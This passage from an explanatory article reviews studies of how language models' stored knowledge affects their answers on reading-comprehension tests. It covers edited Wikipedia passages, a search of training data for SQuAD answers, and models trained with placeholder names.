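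Tighidet and colleagues also tested articles in which they had replaced varying shares of the names and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. If unfamiliarity were the problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Half-invented articles are the ones that contradict what a model has learned about names it still recognizes, so conflict with that knowledge seems to do more harm than unfamiliarity.

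### Wikipedia passages that have changed since training

Ordinary edits to Wikipedia produce unfamiliar versions of familiar passages without inventing any names. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the September 2025 study that reported low no-passage scores on SQuAD, used such edits to test eight models whose training data is public. The researchers took six question-answering datasets based on Wikipedia, including both versions of SQuAD, HotpotQA and the yes/no dataset BoolQ, and collected other versions of each passage from the site's revision history. For the datasets whose answers come from the text, they kept only versions that still contained an answer. They used a small language model to score how similar in meaning each version was to the article of the same title in the tested model's training data, then sorted the passages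 into ten bands by similarity.

Accuracy mostly fell as similarity fell, by an average of about 6.6 points for every 0.1 of similarity across models and datasets. The size of the drop varied a good deal, and it was much steeper on SQuAD 2.0 than on HotpotQA. Accuracy still fell when the researchers used other similarity measures, prompted the models to reason step by step, or tested them before instruction training. People's accuracy, measured on four of the datasets, did not consistently fall with similarity, so the edited passages were apparently still good enough to answer from.

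The most extreme result was on BoolQ, where one 7-billion-parameter model got 71.1% right in the most similar band and 12.5% in one of the least similar, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing yes or no. This is probably because the researchers had removed every question the model could answer without the passage, which for this model was 49% of BoolQ. Without the passage, the model had answered the remaining questions wrongly or declined to answer, so it would score zero if it ignored the passage and repeated those responses. The low score is therefore consistent with the model falling back on parametric knowledge when the passage looked unfamiliar. It could also mean that the passage no longer settled the question, which is harder to rule out here because a "yes" can't be searched for in the text. The band may also have held very few questions, since 12.5% is one in eight.

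The study is also not strictly paired, because different bands contain different questions. Passages that editors changed heavily may have covered different topics, or been worse written, than those they left alone. The human scores partly address this problem. Still, the results are better evidence that drift and accuracy are correlated than of how much drift lowers accuracy.

### Checking whether the answer was in the training text

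Similarity to a training article is an indirect measure of what a model could have learned. *NanoKnow* (February 2026) instead looks for the answer itself in the 97 million web documents used to train a family of small open models. For each question, a search program retrieves the 100 most relevant documents and checks them for the answer string. Because many matches are accidental, a language model then checks whether the text around each match answers the question. For a question asking who a Justin Bieber song is about, the string "Rihanna" appeared in a passage on Icelandic musicians.

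By this test, the training text contained the answers to 70.9% of SQuAD's questions. To check the sorting, the researchers had one model answer the remaining questions without a passage, and it got only 1.5% right.

They then gave the models the original SQuAD passage and compared the two groups of questions. The table gives accuracy for two models, with 1.9 billion and 2.2 billion parameters, scored by exact match with the reference answer and by a language model judge.

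| | Answer in training text (%) | Answer not found there (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion, exact match | 67.2 | 55.4 | 11.8 |
| 1.9 billion, judge | 73.6 | 68.8 | 4.8 |
| 2.2 billion, exact match | 72.1 | 61.0 | 11.1 |
| 2.2 billion, judge | 77.9 | 73.7 | 4.2 |

The researchers conclude that parametric knowledge helps even when the passage contains the answer. The judge's scores show a much smaller effect than exact match does, and part of that smaller effect may come from the questions themselves. An answer that never appears in a relevant place on the web is likely to be a long or awkward phrase, which is harder to pick out exactly. As with the edited passages, the two groups contain different questions. A fully paired test would put the same questions to two models, one trained on data that includes the answers and one trained on data that doesn't.

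### Training models that hold few facts

Cohen and colleagues trained seven pairs of models, which differed in size or in the amount of training text. One model in each pair learned from text with placeholders instead of names, and could answer almost no SQuAD questions without the passage. With the passage, it did better than its ordinary counterpart at every size, for example 59.8% against 55.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair. The effect grew with the share of names replaced. When the researchers replaced half of the names, average accuracy without a passage fell from 34.1% to 20.9%, and with full replacement to 2.9%, while average accuracy on four tests with the text supplied rose from 43.1% to 48.1%. Masking random words at the same rate raised accuracy by only about one point. At least for small models, stored facts about named things are evidently not needed to find an answer in a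 short text, and may interfere. The size of the gain is less certain, because the placeholders also appeared in the test. A label such as "PERSON184" identifies its referent as a person, which narrows down the answer to any "who" question. On the fact-checking test FEVER, restoring the natural names lowered the score from 93.8 to 89.6, still above the 82.7 to 87.5 of the ordinary models. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, a tiny amount by commercial standards, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern would hold at full scale.
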